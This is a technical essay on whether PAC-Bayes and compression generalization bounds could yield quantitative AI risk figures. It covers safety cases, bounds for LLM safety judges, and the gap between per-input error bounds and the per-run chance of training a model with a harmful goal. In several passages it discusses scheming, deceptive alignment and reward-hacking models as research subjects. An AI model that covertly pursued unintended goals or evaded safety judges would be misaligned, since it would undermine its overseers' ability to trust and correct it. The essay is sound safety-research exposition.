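# Whether PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can turn assumptions about inductive bias into quantitative AI risk bounds

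## What is a generalization bound, and what would a bound on AI risk say?

A generalization bound is a theorem that uses a trained model's error rate on data already collected to put a ceiling on its error rate on new data of the same kind. The theory goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis around 1970, and the branch known as PAC-Bayes ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") dates from the late 1990s. For a long time, the ceilings for deep neural networks were too high to be useful. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first informative ones in 2017. People had already hoped to turn a belief about what kind of model training tends to produce into a number for the risk that an AI system is dangerous, and progress since 2017 has made that hope look more concrete.

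### Loss, risk and the sample

Take an office that runs a spam filter. A message arrives and the filter labels it spam or not spam. The *loss* is the penalty for that one decision, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *population risk* is the average loss over the whole stream of mail that the office could receive, including mail that nobody has sent yet, so nobody can observe it directly. What the office can do is pull out 1,000 messages, have someone label them by hand, and count the filter's mistakes. If there are 20, the *empirical risk* is 2%. In symbols, for a filter f, a message X with true label Y, and a sample of n messages:

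population risk: R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

empirical risk: r(f) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ) over the sample

How far the 2% can lie from the truth depends on how the office picked its thousand messages. The usual assumption is that they are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): every message comes from the same stream as the mail the filter will face, and the choice of one has no influence on the choice of another. A thousand messages from one phishing campaign on a Monday morning would fail on both counts. Where the assumption does hold, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives a ceiling for a filter that someone fixed before drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

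R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The symbol δ is the *confidence parameter*, the probability that an unlucky sample makes the ceiling false. With 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the office can conclude that the filter's population risk is at most 5.9%. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the ceiling to 6.8%. With 100,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the margin falls to 0.4 points.

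If the office also used the same thousand messages to choose the filter, the 2% tends to understate the filter's true error rate, because the office kept whichever candidate happened to do well on them. The theorem then has to cover every candidate at once, and the margin grows with the number of candidates. The increase can be modest. In an example of Alquier's, the best of 100 classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 examples, and the upper bound on its true error rate is 32.2% with 95% confidence.

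Training a neural network, however, means choosing among an enormous number of candidates. Alquier also considers a toy network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and supposes that it labels all 10,000 of its training images correctly. The tutorial gives an upper bound of 13.58 on its error rate, though the formula as printed works out to about 5.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so both figures are useless, and such a bound is called *vacuous*. An upper bound of 50% is also vacuous when there are two equally common labels, because random guessing achieves the same error rate.

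Large networks nevertheless do well on new data, so counting candidates must leave something out. Much of what it leaves out is *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. For example, two filters might agree on all 1,000 messages, even though one relies on their wording and the other on their hour of arrival. Both fit the sample equally well, so which one training produces depends on the procedure's inductive bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a study of why networks that fit their data perfectly can still generalize, stresses that every learning algorithm has an inductive bias, which is good in some domains and not in others. In neural networks the bias is also implicit, meaning that nobody designed it deliberately.

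This vocabulary carries over to AI safety with little change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes bounds for *safety judges*, models that classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. The message becomes a prompt together with the monitored model's response, and the judge incurs a loss of 1 when its verdict differs from the true label. (The paper also bounds a second loss, which scores how good the judge's stated probabilities are.) Population risk is then the judge's average loss over the prompts and responses that will occur in use, and the confidence is 95%. This measures how often the judge mislabels responses, not how likely the monitored model is to do something terrible. Under the right-or-wrong loss, missing a recipe for a weapon also counts the same as needlessly flagging a harmless joke.

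### What a safety case asks for

Safety engineers use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and others have since adopted them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a few AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use safety cases for partial or specific risks, while some researchers want them to support the much larger claim that a catastrophe is improbable enough to accept.

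Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spell out that larger claim. The probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a *deployment window* has to fall below a threshold, and their example of a threshold is 0.1%. The window is the period for which an approval lasts before someone must reassess it. A catastrophe is devastation of a severity stated in advance, such as thousands of deaths. So a quantitative safety claim has the form:

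P(unacceptable outcome during the stated period of use) ≤ some number.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks such a number into factors for one kind of danger, scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The probability of an unacceptable outcome from scheming is the product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the product is 0.001, which equals the 0.1% threshold.

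Balesni and colleagues expect that such figures, if produced with current methods, would very likely be miscalibrated. They also regard the science behind the middle factor as not mature enough to support a safety case. Inductive bias would enter through that factor. One of their supporting arguments, "alignment via training", is that training is unlikely to produce a scheming model.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of number, an upper bound on the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned. This is much closer to a generalization bound. They hope to get it by training models to debate each other, but they do not think a strong argument of this sort is possible yet. Even with the bound, they would still need to show that a system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where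 it is used. They therefore consider only settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. They think too much of the evidence comes from testing a finished system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and passing tests without crashing is only one part of the argument for its safety. The same objection applies to an error bound on a finished model. A bound that drew on knowledge of how training works would at least take development into account, which is part of its appeal.

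### From a preference among models to a number

People who argue about whether training will produce dangerous goals already appeal to inductive bias, but their arguments are qualitative and don't provide a number to use in a safety case. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses deceptive alignment, in which a system has a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. The report rates one pathway to this outcome as anything from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and on where it is deployed. One hopeful argument is that well-behaved solutions are also the simple ones, so a training process that favours simplicity will find them. But *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the same preference can favour simplistic and dangerous alternatives to a complex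 system of human values.

PAC-Bayes theory is attractive here because its bounds depend on a preference among models. Before seeing the data, the analyst divides a fixed total weight among the possible models. This weighting is called the *prior*. If two models perform equally well on the sample, the one with more prior weight gets a lower ceiling on its error. Compression bounds work the same way, with more weight given to models that take fewer bits to write down. So if training favours simple solutions, and simple solutions get low ceilings, perhaps an assumption about inductive bias could be turned into a risk figure. This hope is reasonable, but whether it holds up depends first on which event the figure would give the probability of.

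### Three probabilities that sound alike

"The chance that the model misbehaves" can mean at least three things, and they differ in what varies and what stays fixed.

The *per-input probability* is the probability that a trained model with fixed weights makes an error on a randomly drawn input. If the spam filter mislabels 3% of the office's mail, its per-input probability is 3%. When the loss is either 0 or 1, this probability equals the population risk. A generalization bound puts an upper limit on it.

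The confidence parameter δ is a probability over draws of the sample. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares it to the probability in a confidence interval, where the dataset is random and the model is fixed. Suppose many offices have identical mail and identical filters, and each draws its own 1,000 messages to compute an upper bound on the filter's risk at δ = 0.05. At most about one office in twenty will get a bound below the true risk, and no office can tell from its own sample whether it is one of them. Lowering δ to one in a million would make the bounds more trustworthy but would not change the filters. A bound that holds "with 95% confidence" therefore does not imply a 5% chance of disaster.

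The *per-run probability* is how often a training recipe would yield a model with a harmful *learned goal*, meaning a harmful end towards which its behaviour is directed, if developers repeated the recipe with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial weights, so changing it produces a different model. The middle factor of Balesni and colleagues is largely a probability of this kind.

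*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented variation between training runs across many fields. Models that performed equally well on ordinary test data performed differently under stress tests because of choices as arbitrary as the random seed. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for giving dangerous advice and tried several ways of confining the bad behaviour to a special training context. For all but one of these methods, at least one seed produced a model whose misbehaviour spread outside that context. When they also rewarded following instructions, that skill rose steadily in every run. An average over runs therefore describes the skill well, but it hides the difference between runs in which the misbehaviour spread and runs in which it stayed confined.

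Estimating a per-run probability takes many training runs, because each run counts as only one observation. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward and then measured how much they misbehaved elsewhere. Under one recipe, the misalignment scores of individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. They point out that error bars based on the number of evaluation samples can understate this variation, and they redo their comparisons treating each run as one observation. With only four or five runs per condition, the smallest p-value their test could return was 0.008, however many test prompts they used.

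A bound on the per-input probability does not bound the per-run probability. Suppose one training run in a hundred yields a model with a harmful goal, and that this model acts on the goal for one input in a million and otherwise makes no errors. A certificate that the error rate is below 0.1% would be true of that model and of the 99 harmless ones. A cruder training recipe, whose models always err on 5% of inputs but never acquire a harmful goal, would get much worse certificates. A low bound is useful because it rules out models that often misbehave on the kind of input sampled, but it does not limit how often training produces harmful models that rarely misbehave on such inputs.

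The bound that Lamb and colleagues use holds for every model in the class simultaneously and makes no assumption about the learning algorithm. This generality is useful for certifying one particular judge, but it also means that the bound contains no information about how often the algorithm would arrive at that judge, or at any other.

Four obstacles stand between such bounds and a figure that a safety case could use.

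- **Rare events:** an average error rate can be low while all the harm comes from what Clymer and colleagues call "black swans", inputs rare enough to be missing from an evaluation but common enough to occur in deployment.
- **Goals that fit the same data:** a model with a safe goal and a model with a harmful one may behave identically on every example in the sample, and then their empirical risks are equal.
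- **Changed conditions:** a bound applies to the distribution that supplied the sample, and Lamb and colleagues place any change to the monitored model, its settings or its prompts beyond the scope of their work.
- **The choice of prior:** any prior at all amounts to a preference for simplicity in some description language, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes, so calling a prior "simple" does not justify it.

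## How does a preference for some models become a number?

The preference enters when an analyst divides the confidence parameter δ among the models. For a single filter that someone fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample flatters it by more than a margin s:

P( R(f) > r(f) + s ) ≤ exp(−2ns²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin from the spam-filter example, √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ). If the office picks its filter after looking at the sample, the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. Alquier proves this using the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The analyst can therefore divide the total allowed failure probability δ among the candidates.

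With M candidates and equal shares, each gets δ/M, and the margin becomes √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ). This is the counting bound that came to 5.9 for the toy network with a million weights. But the union bound doesn't require equal shares. Suppose model h gets the share δ × P(h), where P(h) is its prior weight and the weights of all the models add up to at most 1. Putting that share into Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model at once,

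R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls this the countable hypothesis bound because it works even for an infinite set of models, as long as they can be listed one by one. The term ln(1/P(h)) is larger for models given less weight, which makes their bound looser. Since the total weight cannot exceed 1, giving some models more weight to tighten their bound leaves less weight for others.

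### Paying in bits

A practical way to set the prices is to choose a code for writing models down. The code has to be *prefix-free*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a decoder reading a stream of bits can tell where each model ends. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, where L is a codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. (Imagine flipping a fair coin to produce the bits. The flips begin with at most one codeword, and they begin with a particular codeword of length L with probability 2^(−L), so these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.) A model of L bits can therefore have the weight 2^(−L), and the bound becomes

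R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If a model has a 1,000-bit description and makes no errors on a million training examples, and δ is 0.05, the description contributes 1,000 × 0.693 = 693 to the numerator and the confidence level contributes ln 20, about 3. The bound is √(696 / 2,000,000), or about 1.87%. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion raises the bound only to 1.89%.

A model with no training errors deserves a better bound than this. If its true error rate is q, it gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Setting that equal to the model's share of the failure budget, δ × 2^(−L), gives

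R(h) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which is about 0.0007 in the example, some 27 times lower. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful at low error rates because it allows for as much random variation as a model with a 50% error rate would show. The error count of a model that hardly ever errs varies far less.

Both formulas depend mainly on the number of bits per training example. Storing a million weights at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits, and with a million examples the square-root form gives a bound of 2.35, which is vacuous. For that bound to fall below 50% with no training errors, the description has to be shorter than about 720,000 bits, or 90 kilobytes. The toy network had only 10,000 images, but if a code fixed in advance could describe its final weights in 1,000 bits, its bound would fall from 5.9 to 0.19.

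### From single models to distributions

The weights of a neural network are usually treated as real numbers, so their possible settings can't be listed. A smooth prior gives any exact setting zero probability, which makes the penalty for that setting infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by assigning a penalty to a distribution of models instead of a single model. Alquier describes them as generalizing the union bound to any set of models, including continuous ones.

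The analyst chooses a distribution Q over models after seeing the data. This is the *posterior*, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. David McAllester's bound, in a form now in common use, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

Here E_Q is an average over models drawn from Q. The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, and it measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one model, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the earlier one with a slightly larger logarithm.

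Spreading the posterior Q over several models lowers its KL divergence from the prior. Suppose a small network has 100 weights of 10 bits each, and the prior treats all 2^1,000 settings equally. A posterior concentrated on one setting has a divergence of 1,000 bits. If the last three bits of every weight do not affect the network's errors, there are 2^300 equally good settings, and a posterior spread evenly over them has a divergence of only 700 bits. With a million examples and no training errors, this reduces McAllester's bound from 0.0188 to 0.0157. Wilson explains the reduction in terms of a sender transmitting a model. If it does not matter which of the good models the sender transmits, the choice among them can carry 300 bits of other information, so those bits are not really part of the model's description.

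However, the guarantee now covers the average risk of models drawn at random from Q, and any one of them could be worse than that average. Lamb and colleagues therefore put all the posterior weight on a single judge, since a safety system normally runs one fixed judge. They give up the saving, but their certificate applies to the model actually in use.

A sketch of the proof shows where the prior matters. For any positive number λ, the quantity exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) is large when model h does much better on the sample than it would on new data.

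1. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of this quantity over samples to exp(λ²/8n) for any fixed model. Because the analyst fixed the prior before drawing the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over models drawn from the prior.
2. Markov's inequality turns that into a claim about the one sample in hand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over the prior is at most exp(λ²/8n)/δ.
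3. A formula of Donsker and Varadhan carries the result from the prior to any posterior. For any function g, E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)].

Using λ(R − r) as the function g gives

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + λ/8n + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

This bound is due to Olivier Catoni. Only the first step requires the prior to be independent of the data, and no step depends on how Q was chosen.

### What the tighter forms gain

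Catoni's version has no square root, which makes it easy to minimize. For a given λ, the best posterior multiplies each model's prior weight by exp(−λr(h)) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a model's weight falls exponentially as its training error rises. A training method can be designed to approximate this distribution directly. But the analyst has to choose λ before seeing the sample, and a poor choice loosens the bound. McAllester's form has no λ but includes an extra ln(2√n), which is about 8 in the running example, compared with 693 for the description.

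The Seeger–Langford bound makes a larger difference. It replaces the gap R − r with a measure suited to error rates, the KL divergence between two biased coins:

kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)).

The Seeger–Langford form of the bound is kl(E_Q[r] ‖ E_Q[R]) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n, which is solved numerically for the largest population risk that satisfies it. When there are no training errors, the result is about 0.0007, almost the same as the special formula for that case gives. The bound also covers models that make training errors. If the 1,000-bit model errs on 2% of its million training examples, McAllester's form limits its population risk to 3.9%, and the Seeger–Langford form limits it to 2.6%. The Seeger–Langford form is never looser than McAllester's, and its advantage is greatest at low error rates, where a safety application would ideally operate.

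Catoni also found a form with this sensitivity to low error rates, which again requires choosing λ in advance. Earlier compression-based work on language models used it with a fixed λ. Lamb and colleagues use a generalized version that holds for all values of λ at once, so they can pick the best one after seeing the data without adding a penalty to the bound. The minimum over λ equals the Seeger–Langford value, so the two are different ways of computing the same number.

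### The Solomonoff prior

All of these bounds leave the choice of prior open. Recent work on language models mostly uses the *Solomonoff prior*, an idea Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives each model the weight 2^(−K), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Here K is the model's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs the model.

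No algorithm can compute K in general, because there is no general way to establish that a program is the shortest one that works. But any description of the model that the fixed decoder can read is at least as long as the shortest one, so using its length in the formula still gives a valid upper bound, though it may be looser. An analyst can therefore compress the model with ordinary software and use the length of the file. In Wilson's summary, the procedure is to train the model with any optimizer, measure its training loss and the size of the stored file, and put both into the formula.

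The description must also include the file's length, because ordinary files are not prefix-free, meaning that one file can be the beginning of another. Lamb and colleagues encode the length with a compact code, which adds 16 bits to a 1,000-bit file.

The decoder can include anything that was fixed without looking at the sample, such as the architecture or the random seed, without adding to the description's length. For a fine-tuned model, it can also include the entire original model, so the description only has to cover the change. In one configuration that Lamb and colleagues describe, the change to a judge with eight billion parameters takes 80 bits before they add the file's length. The judge can still be complex, because those bits describe only a short edit to a very long object that the bound takes as given.

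The theorem applies only if the original model doesn't depend on the sample used to certify the edit, so the model's training data can't include examples from that sample. The analyst can make choices after seeing the sample, but the description has to include them. An analyst who tries 1,000 compression settings and keeps the best one has to add 10 bits to identify it.

The programming language is also a choice. Switching languages lengthens a program's description by at most the length of a translator. This length is constant, but it matters at this scale. A 1,000-bit translator would double the description length in the running example and raise the square-root bound from 0.019 to 0.026.

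In practice, the Solomonoff prior is just a way to turn code lengths into prior probabilities. An analyst could define the prior directly from the compressor's file lengths, without Kolmogorov complexity, and calculate the same bound. The bound does not assume that nature or gradient descent draws models from this prior.

### The theorem never asks how anyone found the model

The inputs to the risk bound are the training errors, the number of examples, the confidence parameter and a penalty for the model that depends on a prior. An assumption about inductive bias is not one of them. Wilson stresses that the prior need not have generated the model, contain the true solution or play any part in training. A prior that suits the trained model poorly only loosens the bound.

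A poorly chosen code makes a bound looser but does not invalidate it. Suppose three analysts write down the same error-free model in different codes. The first needs 1,000 bits and gets an error bound of 0.019. The second needs 100,000 bits and gets 0.186. The third needs ten million bits and gets 1.86, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Each analyst's procedure still gives a false bound on at most 5% of samples.

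Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use this freedom in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They study language models that learn by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. They first train a large "teacher" with no limit on its complexity, then train a "student" to reproduce what the teacher learned. The student's changes to the original model can be described in very few bits. The bound has a term for the length of this description but none for the teacher, although the teacher did most of the searching. The bound can also certify a different score from the one that training optimized.

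An inductive bias helps to explain why the bound comes out low, but the bound does not assume it. If gradient descent favours functions with short descriptions, the models it finds will tend to compress well, and analysts will tend to get low bounds. The bound uses the measured length of the compressed file, so a short file supports a low bound even for someone who doubts the bias, and being sure of the bias does not lower the bound if the file is long.

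These bounds are attractive for safety because they need no theory of training, so an error in such a theory cannot invalidate them. They would hold even for a model whose training we knew nothing about. But because the bounds don't depend on such a theory, a better understanding of inductive bias does not lower them by itself. It can help only indirectly, by suggesting a better code to fix in advance or a way to train models that compress further. Treating the prior as the actual probability that training produces each model is a much stronger assumption, which these theorems neither need nor support.

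The only strict rule is that the analyst must commit to the language before seeing the sample. After training, anyone can invent a language in which the finished model has a one-bit name. Putting L = 1 into the formula would then give a strong bound even for a model that had merely memorized its training data, but the bound would be worthless because the sample influenced the prior. Sterkenburg's 2025 paper on regularization, also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, quotes a standard textbook on this point, which says that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

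### Simplicity or scarcity?

If no model inherently generalizes better than another, it is odd to describe these bounds as a mathematical proof of Occam's razor (the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations), as people have done since the 1980s. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) traces this objection to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was incidental to his analysis because any other collection with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

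Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, numbers all possible classification rules in some order and considers only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime number m up to the sample size n. Most of these rules are enormous; the serial number has 2,185 digits for m = 5 and nearly 700,000 for m = 7. With a million examples, only 78,498 primes are eligible, so by the union bound a rule from this set that makes no training errors has a population risk of at most 0.000014, with 95% confidence. That is about 50 times smaller than the bound for the 1,000-bit model. Shalizi concludes that the bound is tight entirely because the search is restricted, and that short rules do well in these theorems only because there are few of them.

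*PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (Herrmann, 2020) formalises the objection by proving a theorem that closely parallels the usual theorem. Read in the same way, it would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex hypotheses.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions of ever greater length. They grant that this does not rescue the case for simplicity, since the objection needs only some small set of hypotheses chosen for other reasons. In a later comment on the exchange, Shalizi thinks that Herrmann's construction is well defined but depends on how one writes the hypotheses down, and that the same is true of the original Occam results.

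Their more important point is that a small set is useful only if it contains a good model. Shalizi's bound is correct, but it is useful only if one of those 78,498 rules fits the data, and there is no reason to expect that. If the rules bear no relation to the labels, and the two labels are equally common, even the best rule will be wrong on nearly half of the million examples. To get a good rule into an arbitrary small set, someone must already know something about the answer. Ordering rules by length requires less prior knowledge, because one can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits. Complexity cannot fall below zero, so there is an obvious place to start, and the search eventually reaches any rule with a finite description. Even so, Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard this as only a practical justification. They agree with Herrmann that the theorems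 give no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Sterkenburg offers a different defence, which does not require the world to be simple. Favouring some models in advance can help a lot if they turn out to fit and does little harm if they don't. In the toy network, giving equal prior weight to every setting of the million parameters results in a penalty of a million bits for each setting. Suppose the analyst instead gives half the total prior weight to a code for simple settings and spreads the other half equally over all settings. A setting with a 1,000-bit description then has a penalty of at most 1,001 bits, and no setting has a penalty above 1,000,001 bits, only one more than before.

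This is a good argument for favouring some models, but it gives no reason to favour any particular ones. The analyst could give half the weight to Shalizi's primes on exactly the same terms. The contrast between "simple" and "scarce" partly disappears, because any set of prior weights corresponds to a prefix-free code in which the favoured models have the short names. In a code built around Shalizi's formula, 17 bits are enough to pick out any of those gigantic rules. So the objection is right about the theorem, which gives tighter bounds, other things equal, for models that are short in whatever code the analyst fixed, whether or not anyone would call them simple.

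Experience with real networks and real data makes ordinary compression a better bet than prime numbers. Wilson points to evidence that neural networks, and large transformers in particular, are biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real-world data also tends to have low complexity. Both conditions are necessary. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that deep networks learn simple Boolean functions well but do poorly on the vast majority, which are complex, and do no better than chance across all Boolean functions. A network trained on a complex function could still fit its sample, but it would often be wrong on new inputs, and no code fixed in advance could be expected to give the network a short description.

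## How tight are the bounds for real networks and language models?

Since 2017, researchers have measured the description lengths of larger and larger real networks, and they have now computed bounds for language models with 70 billion weights. For some heavily compressed fine-tuned models, the bounds come within about ten percentage points of the measured accuracy. Most of the bounds apply to a compressed or randomized copy rather than the model people use, so interpreting a result requires knowing which model, loss and kind of new data its bound covers.

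### Image classifiers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) sought an informative PAC-Bayes bound for networks with millions of weights but only tens of thousands of training images. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and were sorted into two classes. Informative PAC-Bayes bounds already existed, but for networks with two hidden units. Older bounds depend on the VC dimension of a whole class of networks, which is roughly the number of examples that the class could label in every possible way. On MNIST, these bounds are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer.

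They first trained a network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. They then replaced each weight with a bell curve and used gradient descent to adjust the curves' centres and widths to make the PAC-Bayes bound as low as possible. A weight that can vary without spoiling the answers can have a wide curve, which lowers the bound as the unneeded last bits did in the 100-weight example. The resulting bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%.

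That result was a breakthrough, but the bound was loose, since held-out data gave upper bounds of around 3%. The PAC-Bayes bound also covers a network that draws fresh random weights each time it classifies a digit, not the network that SGD produced.

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used compression to extend the approach to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In 2022, a team led by Sanae Lotfi trained networks whose weights could move only along a limited number of random directions, so a short list of coefficients could describe each trained network. Wilson cites their 95%-confidence upper bound of 16.6% on the error rate for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Both teams altered training heavily to get networks that compress well, and their bounds apply to those networks.

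### Language models, one document at a time

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The loss is usually the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens that GPT-2 uses gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

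Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first informative bounds for large language models. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they treated whole documents as the independent examples, which makes the sample far smaller. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give almost no probability to a token that then occurs, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With α at 1%, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits.

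The hardest part was keeping the model's description short. Their method, SubLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA generates the entries of the thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, using a random projection fixed in advance. The starting weights are also random and fixed, so the description needs to contain little more than the short list. The team used SubLoRA to train models from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens.

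These results are for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. The "top-1 error" is the proportion of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is wrong.

| How the model was trained | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss on validation data | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
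| (Random guessing) | 15.62 | – | 99.99% |

The ordinary model predicts text best by far, but its bound is uninformative. SubLoRA gives a valid, informative bound for a model that often writes ungrammatical sentences. Larger models trained with SubLoRA, up to 849 million weights, had slightly lower bounds on the loss, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, but none of them is good enough to deploy.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

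Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as a data point. Imagine reading a text one token at a time. Before each token, a fixed model has some expected loss given everything so far. The actual loss then comes out higher or lower than expected, but the difference averages zero whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a *martingale*, like the winnings in a fair game, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift in much the same way as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. With m tokens and losses within a range Δ, the bound is

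average expected loss ≤ average observed loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Since m is now in the billions or trillions, the model's description can be much longer. Lotfi and colleagues computed the bounds for LLaMA2 models that Meta had trained in the ordinary way and other researchers had compressed to about 2 bits per weight. They used Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
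|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| (Random guessing) | 14.97 | 99.99% |

A rough calculation shows where these numbers come from. At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token of data. The square-root term in the bound is then about 0.20, and multiplying it by a loss range of about 19 bits gives a penalty of nearly 4 bits per token. The same calculation gives about 1.2 bits for the 7-billion-weight model. The largest model therefore has the worst bound, even though it predicts text better than the smaller ones.

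These models write good text, a big improvement on SubLoRA. The description also covers the entire model, so the bound holds even if Meta trained on some of the same documents. However, the "expected loss" in the formula is an average over the contexts in the sample. Suppose the sample contains the words "The patient was given", followed by "antibiotics". The bound accounts for other words that could have come next, such as "morphine" or "a", but it does not cover new contexts, such as those in an article that someone writes tomorrow.

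Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still meaningful because many continuations are usually possible, so a model can't do well by memorizing the one that occurred. They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak evidence, because the larger GPT-2 models are better at almost everything, so most measures of quality would correlate across them.

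A comparison with simpler models is more convincing. A Markov chain predicts the next token from a table of which tokens followed the last few in its training data. The best bound for any Markov chain tested was 10.5 bits per token, against 7.6 for a compressed GPT-2, so the GPT-2 bound depends on more than common words and short phrases. The chat versions of LLaMA2 have looser bounds than the originals because fine-tuning for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting web text. The bounds cover only that prediction loss, so a low bound is not direct evidence that a chat model's answers are true or safe.

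### When the data grows with the model

The LLaMA2 comparison holds the data fixed while the model grows, but developers tend to train larger models on more data. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A model stored at 4 bits per weight then takes up about 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size.

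Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied this case. They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the losses actually vary. The main penalty then grows in proportion to the bits per token rather than to their square root, which roughly halves it at 4 bits per weight. In an illustration with 3 bits per weight, they put the bound at about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2 nats, where random guessing costs 11. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

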